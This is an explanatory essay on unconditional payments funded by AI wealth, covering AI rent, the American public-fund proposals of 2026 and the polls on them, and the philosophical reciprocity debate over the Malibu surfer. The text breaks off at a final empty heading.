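# Unconditional payments from AI wealth: fairness, legitimacy and political accountability

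## What payments from AI wealth are, and the two questions they raise

Payments from AI wealth are transfers of money or assets to the public, funded by the income that artificial intelligence earns for its owners. Governments, legislators and AI companies have all proposed them, and several American bills and funds date from 2026. Most versions are unconditional, meaning that recipients do not have to work, look for work or do anything else to get the payment.

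The case for such payments starts from a forecast about wages. Advanced economies rely heavily on taxing work, and most households live on wages. If machines take over much of the work, income shifts to whoever owns the machines, which strains household and public budgets at the same time. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) shows in a formal model that the most a state can collect by taxing labor, as a share of output, falls toward zero as capital's share of income rises toward one. The paper notes that many experts predict the displacement of labor but doesn't treat it as certain, since people may still want some goods and services from other people.

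### Rent and AI rent

In economics, rent is the part of a return that exceeds what was needed to bring the activity about. Suppose investors will put $100 million into a data center only if they expect at least $10 million a year, which covers what the money could earn elsewhere plus something for the risk. If the data center earns $25 million a year, $10 million is the normal return and $15 million is rent. A $15 million tax would still leave the project worth building, but investors who expected a $20 million tax would not have built it.

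This is why economists favor taxing rent where governments can identify it. Land is the classic case, because taxing the value of bare land does not reduce the amount of land. Korinek and Lockwood extend the argument to monopoly profits and to things that may be scarce in an AI economy, such as radio spectrum, rare earth deposits and datasets that nobody can copy. AI rent is income from AI above what its owners need to keep supplying it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists market power, scarcity and crises as the usual sources of such excess returns.

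Profit is much easier to observe than rent, but part of any profit is the normal return, and another part may be compensation for risk. Suppose ten companies each spend $100 million on a new model, knowing that only one will succeed, and the winner takes in $1.1 billion. The winner has earned $990 million more than its outlay and a normal 10 percent return. But the ten companies together spent $1 billion and took in $1.1 billion, which is also a 10 percent return. They could therefore expect no rent when they decided to invest, and none would have invested if the government had announced that it would take the winner's $990 million.

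Profit can also be repayment of money that a company has already spent. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated what OpenAI earned while GPT-5 was its leading model, from August to December 2025. Revenue was about $6 billion and the computing power to serve users cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion. In the four months before GPT-5's release, OpenAI had spent around $5 billion on research and development. The comparison is rough because research can't be cleanly assigned to individual models, but on these figures the gross profit repaid less than half of that spending. Economists call such income quasi-rent. It looks like rent because the owner would keep running an existing model for less, but no company would train the next model without expecting to earn it.

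Reported results can also mislead in the other direction. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The chipmaker Nvidia made $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in one quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Some of Nvidia's profit rewards years of chip design and the risk that demand would never come, but a good deal of it is probably rent. If so, a levy on the companies that train models would miss much of the AI rent that now exists.

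The amount available to share depends on competition and timing. In the model of *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), rents near the start of the transition are too small for a profit tax alone to fund redistribution, so the state must also tax the workers whose skills AI complements. The profit tax is enough only at higher levels of AI productivity. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which considers policy for the United Kingdom, separates the return on robots and other machines, which competition drives down, from the license fees that firms pay for AI software. In that simulation, the lasting surplus comes from the fees, and the ordinary corporate tax captures little of it because firms deduct the fees as a cost. A government could instead encourage rival suppliers until the fees shrank, which would benefit consumers but leave little rent to tax. AI could therefore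 make a country much richer without producing a large fund for payments.

Ownership settles who gets the rent in the absence of any policy. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, writes the return that households earn on their savings as

R = r + θΠ/K

where r is the ordinary return on productive capital, Π is the net rent from automation, K is the capital stock and θ is the share of the rent that belongs to households in the country. If foreigners own all of it, θ is zero and domestic savers earn only r. A household with no savings earns nothing at either rate. Payments from AI wealth would give that household a share anyway, in one of several forms.

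### Cash, funds, shares and gifts

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare the main proposals for a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI and robots that could take many people's jobs. They leave aside how the state raises the money and rank the proposals by how much control each gives citizens over the capital itself, rather than the income it produces. The table lists them from least control to most.

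| Form | What people receive | Their control over the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Company gift | Whatever the owners choose to give | None |
| Universal basic income | A regular unconditional cash payment to every member of a society | Indirect: they elect the lawmakers who tax and regulate firms |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Cash from the returns of a state-owned investment fund, or services that the returns pay for | Through the state, which can act as a shareholder |
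| Universal basic capital | Shares or other assets in each citizen's own name | Direct, if the shares carry votes |

Trammell and Ho go beyond universal basic capital to a deliberately extreme case, in which each citizen owns actual equipment and has a "kill switch" that can turn it off, much as strikers withhold their labor. They care about control because of a common worry that a promise of income alone would not last once citizens' work had lost its value.

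The ranking is not strict. A democratic state that used its fund's shareholder votes aggressively might give citizens more say over companies than millions of scattered small shareholders would have. A company can also commit in advance, through a windfall clause, to share exceptional profits, which is worth more than an ordinary gift if somebody can enforce the commitment.

The forms also differ in how well they keep their value. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, point out that a fixed cash payment soon becomes trivial in a growing economy unless the law ties it to output or to the capital stock. Income from shares rises with the capital without any new law. People on a basic income would therefore depend on politicians to set the formula or approve each increase. Under universal basic capital, ownership would concentrate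 again if people could sell their shares or accumulate other people's, so Growiec and colleagues would forbid both.

A public dividend is a payment to citizens that its sponsors present as the citizens' share of the return on something they own in common. People may judge a dividend differently from a basic income of the same amount, because few of us think a shareholder owes the company anything in return for a dividend.

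### Three meanings of legitimacy

People often argue about whether these schemes are "legitimate", but the word is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* distinguishes a descriptive sense from a normative one. In the descriptive sense, legitimacy refers to people's beliefs about political authority, and the sociologist Max Weber gave the most influential account of this sense. In the normative sense, it refers to whether the authority deserves those beliefs.

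Debates about payments from AI wealth involve three separate matters. The first is whether a payment is justified, which is a moral question that no opinion poll can settle. The second is the payment's perceived legitimacy, meaning whether people think it is rightful, which surveys and experiments can measure. The third is the perceived legitimacy of the government that pays. People can judge the payment and the government differently. An unelected ruler might hand out oil money that everyone considers fair, while most citizens still think the ruler has no right to office. The money might also change their minds about the ruler, without making the ruler's position any better justified. In a democracy, voters can trust their government and still dislike a payment that looks to them like money for nothing.

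Accountability, which is distinct from all of these, means citizens' ability and willingness to monitor those in power and to reward or punish them. Their ability depends on things like elections and a free press, and their willingness depends on whether they think the effort is worthwhile. A government can be widely believed to have the right to rule and still be accountable to hardly anyone.

### Acceptance and accountability

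One question is whether people accept payments that require nothing in return. Much of ordinary morality rests on reciprocity, the norm that those who share in the benefits of cooperation should contribute if they can. Unconditional payments also go to people who could contribute but choose not to, and taxpayers or workers may resent that. Recipients may have reservations too. The question is partly philosophical, about whether the norm applies to wealth that machines produce, and partly empirical, about what people actually accept.

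The other question is whether the payment, or the revenue behind it, weakens accountability. These are separate possible causes. Alaska and Norway both have funds that hold oil money, but Trammell and Ho note that Alaska's pays out cash while Norway's pays for public services. A country could also pay every citizen a basic income from an ordinary income tax rather than oil or AI rents. If Alaskans watched their government less closely than citizens elsewhere, either the oil revenue or the yearly payment might be responsible. The two might even have opposite effects. Revenue that costs citizens nothing could make them inattentive, while a payment whose size they can see each year could give them a reason to watch the government more closely.

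The same separation matters for inequality. Adding an equal sum to every income leaves the gaps between incomes unchanged, so in the framework of Growiec and colleagues a basic income does not by itself change the variance of incomes, though the tax that funds it can.

"AI revenue" can also come from different sources. Returns on a state's shares in AI companies would be a windfall, meaning public revenue that does not come from taxing the citizens concerned. But Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue as labor's share of income declines, and they count a tax on the AI services that households buy as a consumption tax. People would pay that tax every time they used the services. Two governments could therefore send out identical checks "from AI" even though only one of them taxed its citizens to fund them.

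The fear about accountability is usually presented as one claim, that a state will grow rich from AI, stop needing its people and stop listening to them. This claim is easier to test one step at a time.

A state with large AI revenue may cut taxes, or keep them and spend more. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a state that draws a large part of its revenue from rents rather than from taxing its people. They developed the idea by studying oil producers. Researchers can use budget records to check whether taxes fall when such revenue arrives.

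The next idea is that citizens monitor public money less closely when it didn't come out of their own pockets. Experiments can test this directly by giving a leader or official the same sum to spend, telling some participants that it came from their taxes and others that it was a windfall, and comparing how readily each group punishes misuse.

Any gratitude or dependence comes from the payment, not from the revenue that funds it. Recipients may feel they owe thanks, loyalty or a vote to whoever paid. Dependence is a different motive, since someone who feels no gratitude can still fear losing the money. Dependence could also make citizens harder to govern, if people who live on a payment turn against any politician who tries to change it. Researchers can detect both motives in cash transfer trials, using surveys and election results. Much will depend on who appears to be paying, because a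 gift from a company may earn loyalty for the company and none for the state.

The last link is a less responsive government. Even if citizens become less attentive or more grateful, officials might not behave differently, because courts, rival parties and the press could still hold them in check. To establish this link, researchers have to examine whether services get worse, whether more money goes missing, and whether the politicians responsible keep their jobs.

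## American proposals of 2026 to share AI wealth, and what polls found

In 2026 two AI companies, a senator and the White House each suggested a way to give the American public a share of AI wealth. OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill that would transfer half the stock of the largest AI companies to a national fund. The same month, President Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance expressed interest in having the government own shares in such companies. In October, Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund that would hold some of its own stock. The table compares the four.

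| | OpenAI's fund | Sanders's bill | White House stakes | Anthropic's fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the assets | A nationally managed fund | A trust fund in the Treasury | The federal government, or a body linked to it | A company that Anthropic wholly owns |
| Who pays | AI companies, in part | Current shareholders of large AI companies | Companies that agree to give shares | Anthropic's stockholders |
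| Who receives | Every citizen | Everyone in America, in cash and services | Undecided | Undecided, perhaps "specific populations" |
| Who decides the amount | Undecided | A 5 percent formula, then Congress | Undecided | Anthropic |
| Who can stop it | Congress, or companies that decline to give | Congress or the courts | Congress, or companies that decline to give | Stockholders at the start, Anthropic later |
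| Justification | Everyone should have a stake in AI-driven growth | AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge | The public should be a partner in the industry | The company's mission, including help for workers whom AI harms |

### Donated shares and the White House

OpenAI called the ideas in its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), including the fund, "early and exploratory" and invited others to change them or choose among them. The Decoder reported that the fund would invest in diversified, long-term assets, both in AI companies and in the broader economy. According to Brave New Coin, AI companies would supply part of the starting capital and citizens would receive the returns directly.

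Diversification would partly protect recipients if competition reduced AI companies' profits. A fund that also held shares in manufacturers and retailers could still grow if those companies gained from cheap AI.

The argument for the fund is that wealth will mostly go to those who "own the robots", as Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* puts it, so sharing it means giving more people ownership. OpenAI conceded that the gains might concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI". But its document says only that the returns "could be distributed directly to citizens" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), so a later government could set up the same fund and spend the returns on something else. Tech Policy Press criticized the fund's "vague mechanisms".

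The idea became a little more definite in June, when Trump told reporters about "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", as quoted in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Fortune reported industry estimates that companies might donate 1 to 5 percent of their shares to seed the fund that OpenAI had described. Taxpayers would pay nothing up front, but the administration would probably need either authorization from Congress to hold the shares or a separate body linked to the government to hold them.

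In early July, Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting a 5 percent government stake in each leading AI company, though his rivals had not necessarily agreed. A few days later, PYMNTS (2026) reported in *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* that OpenAI had offered the government a stake but Anthropic had not.

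Members of the administration disagreed about how to use the shares. Munis (2026), in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*, noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly favored a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the equity into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. Bessent's option is a limited form of universal basic capital, since each child would own assets in their own name. Lutnick's would leave the assets with the state, and the public might receive cash, services or no identifiable benefit.

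The government's existing shareholdings work in that last way. New England Diary counted 30 federal deals since January 2025, worth $27 billion, including investments in the chipmaker Intel and in U.S. Steel. Income from federal stock goes back to the government with no use defined in advance, according to an article on sovereign wealth funds in Fortune (2026), and no current rule would direct income from AI stock to people who lose work or pay. If the White House acquired AI shares as it acquired Intel's, the government would get a windfall but pay no dividend. The White House's plans were still unsettled in the fall. When TIME magazine asked Trump about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

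### The Sanders bill

A summary of Sanders's bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes a mandatory one-time tax equal to 50 percent of a company's outstanding equity, payable in stock. It would apply to any company with at least $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centers, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. Companies already over the threshold would owe the tax 90 days after the bill became law, and companies that reached it later would owe the tax within 90 days of qualifying. A company with other lines of business would have to separate them from its AI business, so that the public would own half of only the AI business.

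The definition covers much more than the companies that train models. "Computing infrastructure" would presumably include Nvidia, whose profits probably contain a good deal of today's AI rent. The size of the fund also implies that the definition is broad. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release of June 18, the senator's office valued the public's half at $7 trillion, which means the covered companies would be worth $14 trillion in total. AP's *Philanthropy Anthropic* put Anthropic's value around that time at $965 billion, so half of Anthropic would supply less than a fourteenth of the fund.

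An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the shares. The president would nominate its seven members from a list that Congress provides, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could come from one party. Separate seats would go to people representing labor, privacy and public safety, and to experts in AI safety and in managing large funds. The commission would vote the public's shares, the part of the bill Sanders stressed most. According to Roll Call, he told reporters that the public needed "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments. In the ranking by Trammell and Ho, this is a sovereign wealth fund that would use its votes aggressively, which would give citizens more control over the capital than most such funds do.

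In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argued that AI draws on the collective knowledge of humanity, so the wealth from it should benefit humanity. If that moral argument holds, it supports a payment to everyone, including people whose jobs AI never affects. When the two met in June, Altman told Sanders that the public should have equity in AI companies, but that he could not support a 50 percent stake, according to Munis. Sanders's bill had no official co-sponsors when he introduced it, and Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

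### How much the dividend would be

The fund would release 5 percent of its value each year. If Congress spent the whole amount on equal cash payments, each person would receive

0.05 × V ÷ N

where V is the value of the fund and N is the population. The United States has about 340 million people. With V at $7 trillion, the 5 percent comes to $350 billion, or about $1,030 a head, which matches the figure of "more than $1,000" in the press release. If share prices halved, V would be $3.5 trillion and the payment about $515. To pay everyone $1,000 a month, the fund would have to be worth about $82 trillion.

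The payment would fall gradually, because the bill uses the stock's average market value, as Roll Call reported. Suppose the average covered four years and prices halved at the start of the fourth. That year, the average would fall only to about $6.1 trillion, and the payment to about $900. If prices stayed at that level, the payment would fall to $515 over the next three years.

Finding the cash is a bigger difficulty. The bill forbids the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come from the companies' dividends. A company normally pays the same dividend on every share, and the fund would own only half of them, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total to deliver $350 billion to the fund. Even if Nvidia repeated its $65.3 billion quarter for a whole year and paid out every dollar, it would cover less than two-fifths of the $700 billion, and many of the other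 companies make no profit. If the companies paid dividends worth 1 percent of their value, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $206 a person. The $1,030 is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast, at least for the early years.

Reporters asked Sanders what would happen if the companies kept making no profit. "We're not buying it. We're getting it", he said of the stock, and he argued that the public therefore could not lose money. The public would pay nothing for the stock, so it could not lose a purchase price. But the press release also states that the companies, rather than the federal government, would bear any losses. When a company's value falls, its shareholders bear the loss, and the fund would own half the shares. A fall would also hurt households if they relied on the payment, and Congress if it relied on the money for public services.

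The bill doesn't guarantee cash payments either. According to its summary, Congress could use the money for direct payments "and other measures", such as health care, education and housing. If Congress put half the 5 percent into services, the first payment would be about $515 even at today's valuations. Congress would appropriate the money each year, so payments would depend on the annual budget as well as the stock market.

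### Anthropic's own fund

In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to a fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this structure over a registered charity so that it could switch between forms of giving, and it mentioned donations to nonprofits and "direct distributions to specific populations" as possibilities.

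At the June valuation of $965 billion, 5 percent is worth about $48 billion. That would provide a single payment of about $142 to every American, or about $48,000 to each of a million people who had lost their jobs. The steps could make the fund grow quickly. If the company's value rose by half from the baseline and the board added the 2 percent, the fund would own 7 percent of the company and be worth slightly more than twice as much. The first 5 percent is a commitment, but each later step depends on the board.

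Anthropic gave the labor market as its example. It had already set aside $200 million to study and address the effects of AI on workers, and it suggested that "bolder approaches may be needed". A payment to displaced workers would be justified as compensation for a loss, not by common ownership. It might also attract less resentment than a payment to everybody, because the recipients would be people who used to work. But someone would have to decide whose job AI had taken, which is hard when employers have several reasons to cut staff. Recipients might face no further conditions, but they would first have to qualify, so the payment would not be a universal basic income.

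EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported that the fund's recipients and governance were both still undecided a week after the announcement. The main difference from a public fund is that Americans have no vote on Anthropic's board, while they can vote out a Congress that cuts their dividend. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reported that Anthropic also counts roughly 20 percent of its shares as dedicated to the public good. Most of those shares are pledged by its founders and employees or added by the company to match employees' gifts.

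In a June essay that Roll Call quoted, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, a significant fraction of workers would probably need long-term income support. He mentioned universal basic income, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains, and universal capital accounts as another option. He has not suggested that corporate giving would be enough. Both policies would require legislation, and no company could withdraw them.

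### What the polls asked

The survey company Verasight ran the best-known poll on these proposals, its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), questioning 1,690 American adults on June 18 and 19. It told 849 of them that a senator had proposed requiring AI companies to transfer 50 percent of their stock to "a fund owned by the American public", and 69 percent supported the proposal. The other 841 got the same question with Sanders's name in it, and 64 percent supported the proposal.

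The gap of five points may be chance. Verasight gives a margin of error of 2.8 points for the full sample, which implies about 4 points for each half and more than 5 for the difference between them. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a wider gap among Republicans, with 59 percent in support without Sanders's name and 48 percent with it. His name probably puts some Republicans off, though the party groups are small enough to leave doubt. In the half that didn't see his name, 81 percent of adults under 30 were in favor, compared with 62 percent of those 65 and over.

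Much of this support was mild. In the first group, 21 percent supported the transfer strongly and 48 percent supported it "somewhat". The question also had no "not sure" option. Another question in the same Verasight survey, about whether the government or AI companies should have the final say in disputes about safety, included that option, and 35 percent chose it. Some of the people who "somewhat" supported the transfer may have had no opinion about it before they were asked.

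An older poll that did not mention AI found less support. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) asked about a sovereign wealth fund "owned by the federal government of the United States". It found 36 percent in favor, 37 percent opposed and 27 percent unsure. Three-quarters of the voters did not claim to know what a sovereign wealth fund was. Excluding the unsure, support was 49 percent, still far below the 69 percent in the later poll. AI may have made the idea more attractive in the sixteen months between the polls, or people may prefer a fund that belongs to "the American public" to one that belongs to the federal government. The two questions differ in too many ways to tell.

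Verasight's June question also left out payments, so respondents could have approved of public ownership because it would let the public restrain the companies, or because the money might go to schools. Verasight did ask about payments in another poll, of 1,000 adults, from June 3 to 8. It published the results on July 13 in *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026). Respondents could choose any number of seven policies. The most popular, chosen by 39.9 percent, was a tax on AI companies and data centers to fund a dividend for all Americans.

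The payment's lead was small. Free retraining got 37.3 percent, easier access to unemployment benefits 36.3 percent and an end to tax breaks for data centers 35.9 percent. With a margin of error of 3.1 points, the order of these four could easily be different in another sample. While 39.9 percent selected the payment, the other 60.1 percent did not necessarily oppose it, since people may leave a box empty because they are indifferent or prefer something else. An unconditional payment was about as popular as help aimed at people who work or want to work, but the results don't show which one a person would choose if there were money for only one.

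The pollsters did not ask specifically about recipients who could work but chose not to. "All Americans" includes such people, but respondents may picture families like their own. To measure support for an unconditional payment, a pollster could describe the same dividend to two random groups and tell only one that people who refuse available work would also receive it. If support were much lower in that group, the objection to giving people something for nothing would be stronger than the present results suggest.

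The questions also left out the costs. Half the stock of the largest AI companies would have to come from its present owners, who include retirement savers and billionaires. A tax on AI companies might raise the price of AI services or reduce investment in them. People often approve of a benefit when a poll doesn't state its price, and their support can shrink once they learn it. A fair poll would also describe the drawbacks of doing nothing, such as a greater concentration of wealth.

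The remaining gap in the polling is whether people trust whoever would pay. Verasight found in June that 43 percent of adults thought AI companies' proposals for regulating AI were primarily designed to benefit the companies, while 9 percent thought they were primarily designed to protect the public. Asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge if a model was safe, 30 percent chose the government, 14 percent chose Anthropic, and 56 percent did not feel familiar enough with the situation to say. These questions were about safety and regulation, and someone who trusts the government to test an AI model may not trust it to run a $7 trillion fund or to leave the dividend alone in an election year. But the distrust of companies' motives suggests that some people would be suspicious of a payment from an AI company, whatever its size.

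### Property and investment

Critics of the Sanders bill argue that it would confiscate private property. A congressional report warned that the bill could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). Much could depend on whether courts accept the transfer as a tax. The Constitution lets Congress tax, but it requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes property for public use. If a court ruled that the transfer was a taking, the government would owe shareholders roughly what the stock was worth, which would erase the public's gain. Even as a tax, the measure might violate the rule that Congress must divide "direct" taxes among the states by population. The bill calls it an excise tax, which would help it avoid this rule if the courts accepted the label.

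The moral objection is that the shareholders invested the money and took the risk. Sanders would reply that they built on the work of millions of people whom they did not pay. Donated shares avoid both the legal and the moral problem, but the donors decide how much the public gets. The figures so far start at 5 percent or less, though Anthropic's board could add more as the company grows.

The economic objection is that the tax would discourage future investment. Companies can't un-issue existing stock to escape a tax, so a single unexpected transfer might do little damage if investors believed it would never happen again. But the bill also applies to every new company that reaches $200 million in sales. A 50 percent equity tax takes half of the normal return as well as half of the rent. The data center in the earlier example had to earn its investors at least $10 million a year. If they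 expected it to earn $25 million, they would still fund it, because they would keep $12.5 million. If they expected $15 million, they would keep only $7.5 million and would put their money elsewhere. A tax on rent alone could have collected up to $5 million a year from the $15 million without stopping the project.

Some investors might move abroad instead. The Center Square quoted analysts who expected the bill to send AI companies offshore and leave American ones at a disadvantage. The bill would still tax an existing company that moved offshore if its managers still ran it from the United States or if most of its shareholders stayed the same. Those rules would be less effective against companies founded abroad.

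### The government as regulator and shareholder

A government that owns AI stock would profit from the companies it regulates. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) objects that public ownership "entangles corporate profit and valuation with the public interest". Suppose a regulator is considering a safety rule that would delay new models and cut the value of AI companies by 10 percent. Under the Sanders formula, the drop would eventually cost every American about $100 a year. Voters would notice the lost money but not the accident that the rule prevented. Officials might also favor companies that the state partly owns over new competitors.

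In an October interview, Trump said that he might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and he also threatened penalties for AI agents that go rogue. If the government held those stakes, it would pay part of any fine on either company through the value of its shares.

Sanders sees ownership as strengthening control, because a shareholder with half the votes can block a dangerous product. The bill requires the commissioners to promote public safety and worker welfare, holds them to strict conflict-of-interest standards and forbids using the fund to bail out AI companies. These provisions would help prevent corruption and bailouts. But the commissioners must also promote "financial solvency", and rules about their personal investments don't remove the fund's own interest in a high share price.

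A better reply is that taxation creates the same conflict on a smaller scale. The federal government already takes 21 percent of taxable corporate profits, so it gains when companies do well. A stake would add to that interest, only a little at 5 percent but a great deal at 50 percent. The conflict also depends on what else the fund owns. If AI stock were a small part of a broad portfolio, as OpenAI suggested, a rule that cost AI companies 10 percent of their value would barely change the dividend. The bill instead creates a fund of AI stock and forbids it to sell that stock, in the hope that the commission's votes will promote safety more than the dividend discourages it.

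### Payments as a purchase of consent

Some critics suspect that the companies want something in return. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A government that held their shares would have a reason to protect them from all three. Tech Policy Press called OpenAI's document a "policymercial" and pointed out that OpenAI also uses it to ask governments to build the energy infrastructure that AI needs faster, although nearby communities bear the most direct burdens. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, notes that Anthropic made its pledge while preparing for a record stock offering and as public reactions to AI grew more negative.

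On this view, the payment buys public consent to layoffs, data centers and risks that people would otherwise resist. But governments often compensate people who lose from a policy that benefits others, and a company's selfish motives don't make the money worth less to a household. Anthropic has also ruled out using the fund's equity for lobbying or political giving, though a company that sent money to large numbers of people would still gain goodwill.

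Whether payments buy the public's consent depends on who can cancel them. If a company can cancel a payment when the public turns against it, recipients have a reason to keep quiet. A company could not cancel a dividend set by law, so recipients could campaign against AI companies and still be paid. They would still have a reason to want AI companies to prosper, and that reason would be stronger the more of their income came from the fund.

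## Rawls's surfers and the duty to give something back

In 1988 the American philosopher John Rawls remarked in a footnote that people who surf all day off Malibu must support themselves and have no claim on public funds. The remark addressed a problem in his theory of justice, which judges a society largely by how well its worst-off members do. By income alone, a full-time surfer is among the worst off, so the theory seemed to require the public to support him. Rawls solved this by counting leisure as one of the goods that society distributes. Someone who chooses not to work has a working day's worth of extra leisure, which Rawls treated as equal in value to what the least advantaged receive, so the surfer already has his share.

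The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs replied to Rawls in a 1991 essay, "Why Surfers Should Be Fed". *Should Parasites Own a Share of Paradise?* (Allègre, 2024) recounts that the essay opens with a Republican senator from Hawaii who resented the arrival of "social welfare hippies" and wanted no parasites in paradise. In the debate that followed, the surfer came to stand for anyone who could contribute but prefers not to. Any unconditional payment will reach some such people, and philosophers disagree about whether this wrongs the people who work.

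### The reciprocity objection

The political theorist Stuart White developed the objection most fully. In *Liberal Equality, Exploitation, and the Case for an Unconditional Basic Income* (1997), he argued that a substantial basic income would let citizens who do not work free-ride on those who do, and so exploit them. He turned the objection into a general principle in *The Civic Minimum* (2003), arguing that anyone who willingly shares in what society produces must make a productive contribution in return, in proportion to their abilities.

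White's argument for the principle starts from the right to an income. Suppose the law guarantees everyone a decent minimum. If I claim it as a right that all citizens have, and not as a privilege of mine, I must accept that all of us, including me, have to help keep the scheme going. If that takes work, I should do some of it. The argument doesn't assume that work is good for people or that surfing is a waste of a life.

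White argues that citizens owe a contribution only if they receive a reasonably generous share and have decent opportunities to contribute. In a review of White's book for the Citizen's Income Trust, the philosopher Karl Widerquist notes that White allows no work requirement unless all able-bodied people face it, so an heir who lives on dividends would owe work too.

If reciprocity is a duty to repay a benefit, a surfer could decline the benefit and owe nothing. Lister (2020), in *Reconsidering the reciprocity objection to unconditional basic income*, concludes that the objection must instead treat reciprocity as a limit on what other people owe. On this view, their duty to share with the surfer lapses if he won't do his part. But Van Parijs set out to show that the money was the surfer's to begin with, in which case a limit on sharing would not apply.

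### Van Parijs and the value of a job

Van Parijs builds on a thought experiment by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Castaways with nothing reach an island to which nobody has a better claim. They hand out equal numbers of shells and use them to bid for the fields and fruit trees. Van Parijs adds that some castaways, the Crazies, love work, while others, the Lazies, love leisure. If fields are scarce and the Crazies want more than an equal share, they must pay the Lazies for the land the Lazies give up. A Lazy might live on that payment without working. Because the payment is the price of an asset, the Crazies can't fairly call it charity. Van Parijs thinks a liberal state should not forbid the payment, because doing so would favor one way of life over another.

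The common assets in a modern economy include natural resources and inherited wealth. Van Parijs concedes that taxing these would not raise enough for an adequate basic income, so he counts jobs as a common asset too. Firms often pay more than it takes to fill a post, because better pay encourages loyalty and effort. As a result, some people who would gladly do the same work for less cannot get it. Van Parijs calls the extra pay an employment rent and argues that it belongs to everyone.

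Suppose ten people live in a society with eight jobs. Each job pays 30, though employers could fill all eight at 20. The extra 10 per job is rent, which totals 80. If the government taxes all of the rent and divides it equally, everyone gets 8. Each worker then has 28 (20 plus 8), and each of the two people without a job has 8. Each worker has 2 less than before, but still more than the 20 they would have worked for.

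Suppose one of the two people without a job is looking for one and the other is surfing. The jobseeker has an obvious complaint, since he would do the work for less than 30 and nobody will hire him. Van Parijs would pay the surfer too, because the surfer leaves his share of the scarce jobs to others.

White accepts much of this. According to *Reciprocity and the Guaranteed Income* (Widerquist, 1999), he regards an unconditional income from natural resources and past wealth as reasonably safe from the exploitation objection, though too small to live on. He also accepts that wages contain some rent, but he denies that people can claim the rent on jobs they refuse to do, because a job yields nothing until somebody works. In the example, the 80 exists only because eight people turn up every day. White would divide the product among those willing to work. If the eight workers and the jobseeker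 shared the 80 equally, each would get about 8.9 and the surfer would get nothing.

White imagines two people who wash up on an island where earlier inhabitants left plenty of fishing gear. One fishes all day. The other refuses to fish but asks for half the catch, because catching it would have been impossible without the gear, which they own jointly. Most readers will find this request outrageous, but the example is less damaging to Van Parijs than it looks, because the gear is plentiful. The idle castaway gives up nothing the other needs, so the unused gear is worth nothing by Van Parijs's own method. If they had only one net and had agreed to use it on alternate days, asking for a few fish in exchange for a turn would seem much more reasonable.

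Allègre would refuse even that. He agrees that natural resources belong to everyone, but he thinks common ownership entitles people only to use them, not to collect income from a share they leave unused. He compares it to a tennis court in an apartment complex, where every owner may play but nobody may rent out an hour to a stranger. Land would stay in common ownership, but only those willing to work it could use it. Whether he is right depends on what the common ownership is for. Neighbors build a tennis court to play tennis, but nobody created land for a purpose, so the comparison doesn't settle who should benefit from it.

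Allègre's other criticism is harder to answer. The Lazies' income depends on jobs being scarce, so they can lose when a society becomes richer. If two more jobs opened in the example, all ten people could work, pay would fall to 20 and the employment rent would disappear. This improvement in the economy would cut the surfer's income from 8 to zero.

### Paine's ground-rent and Widerquist's Manhattan

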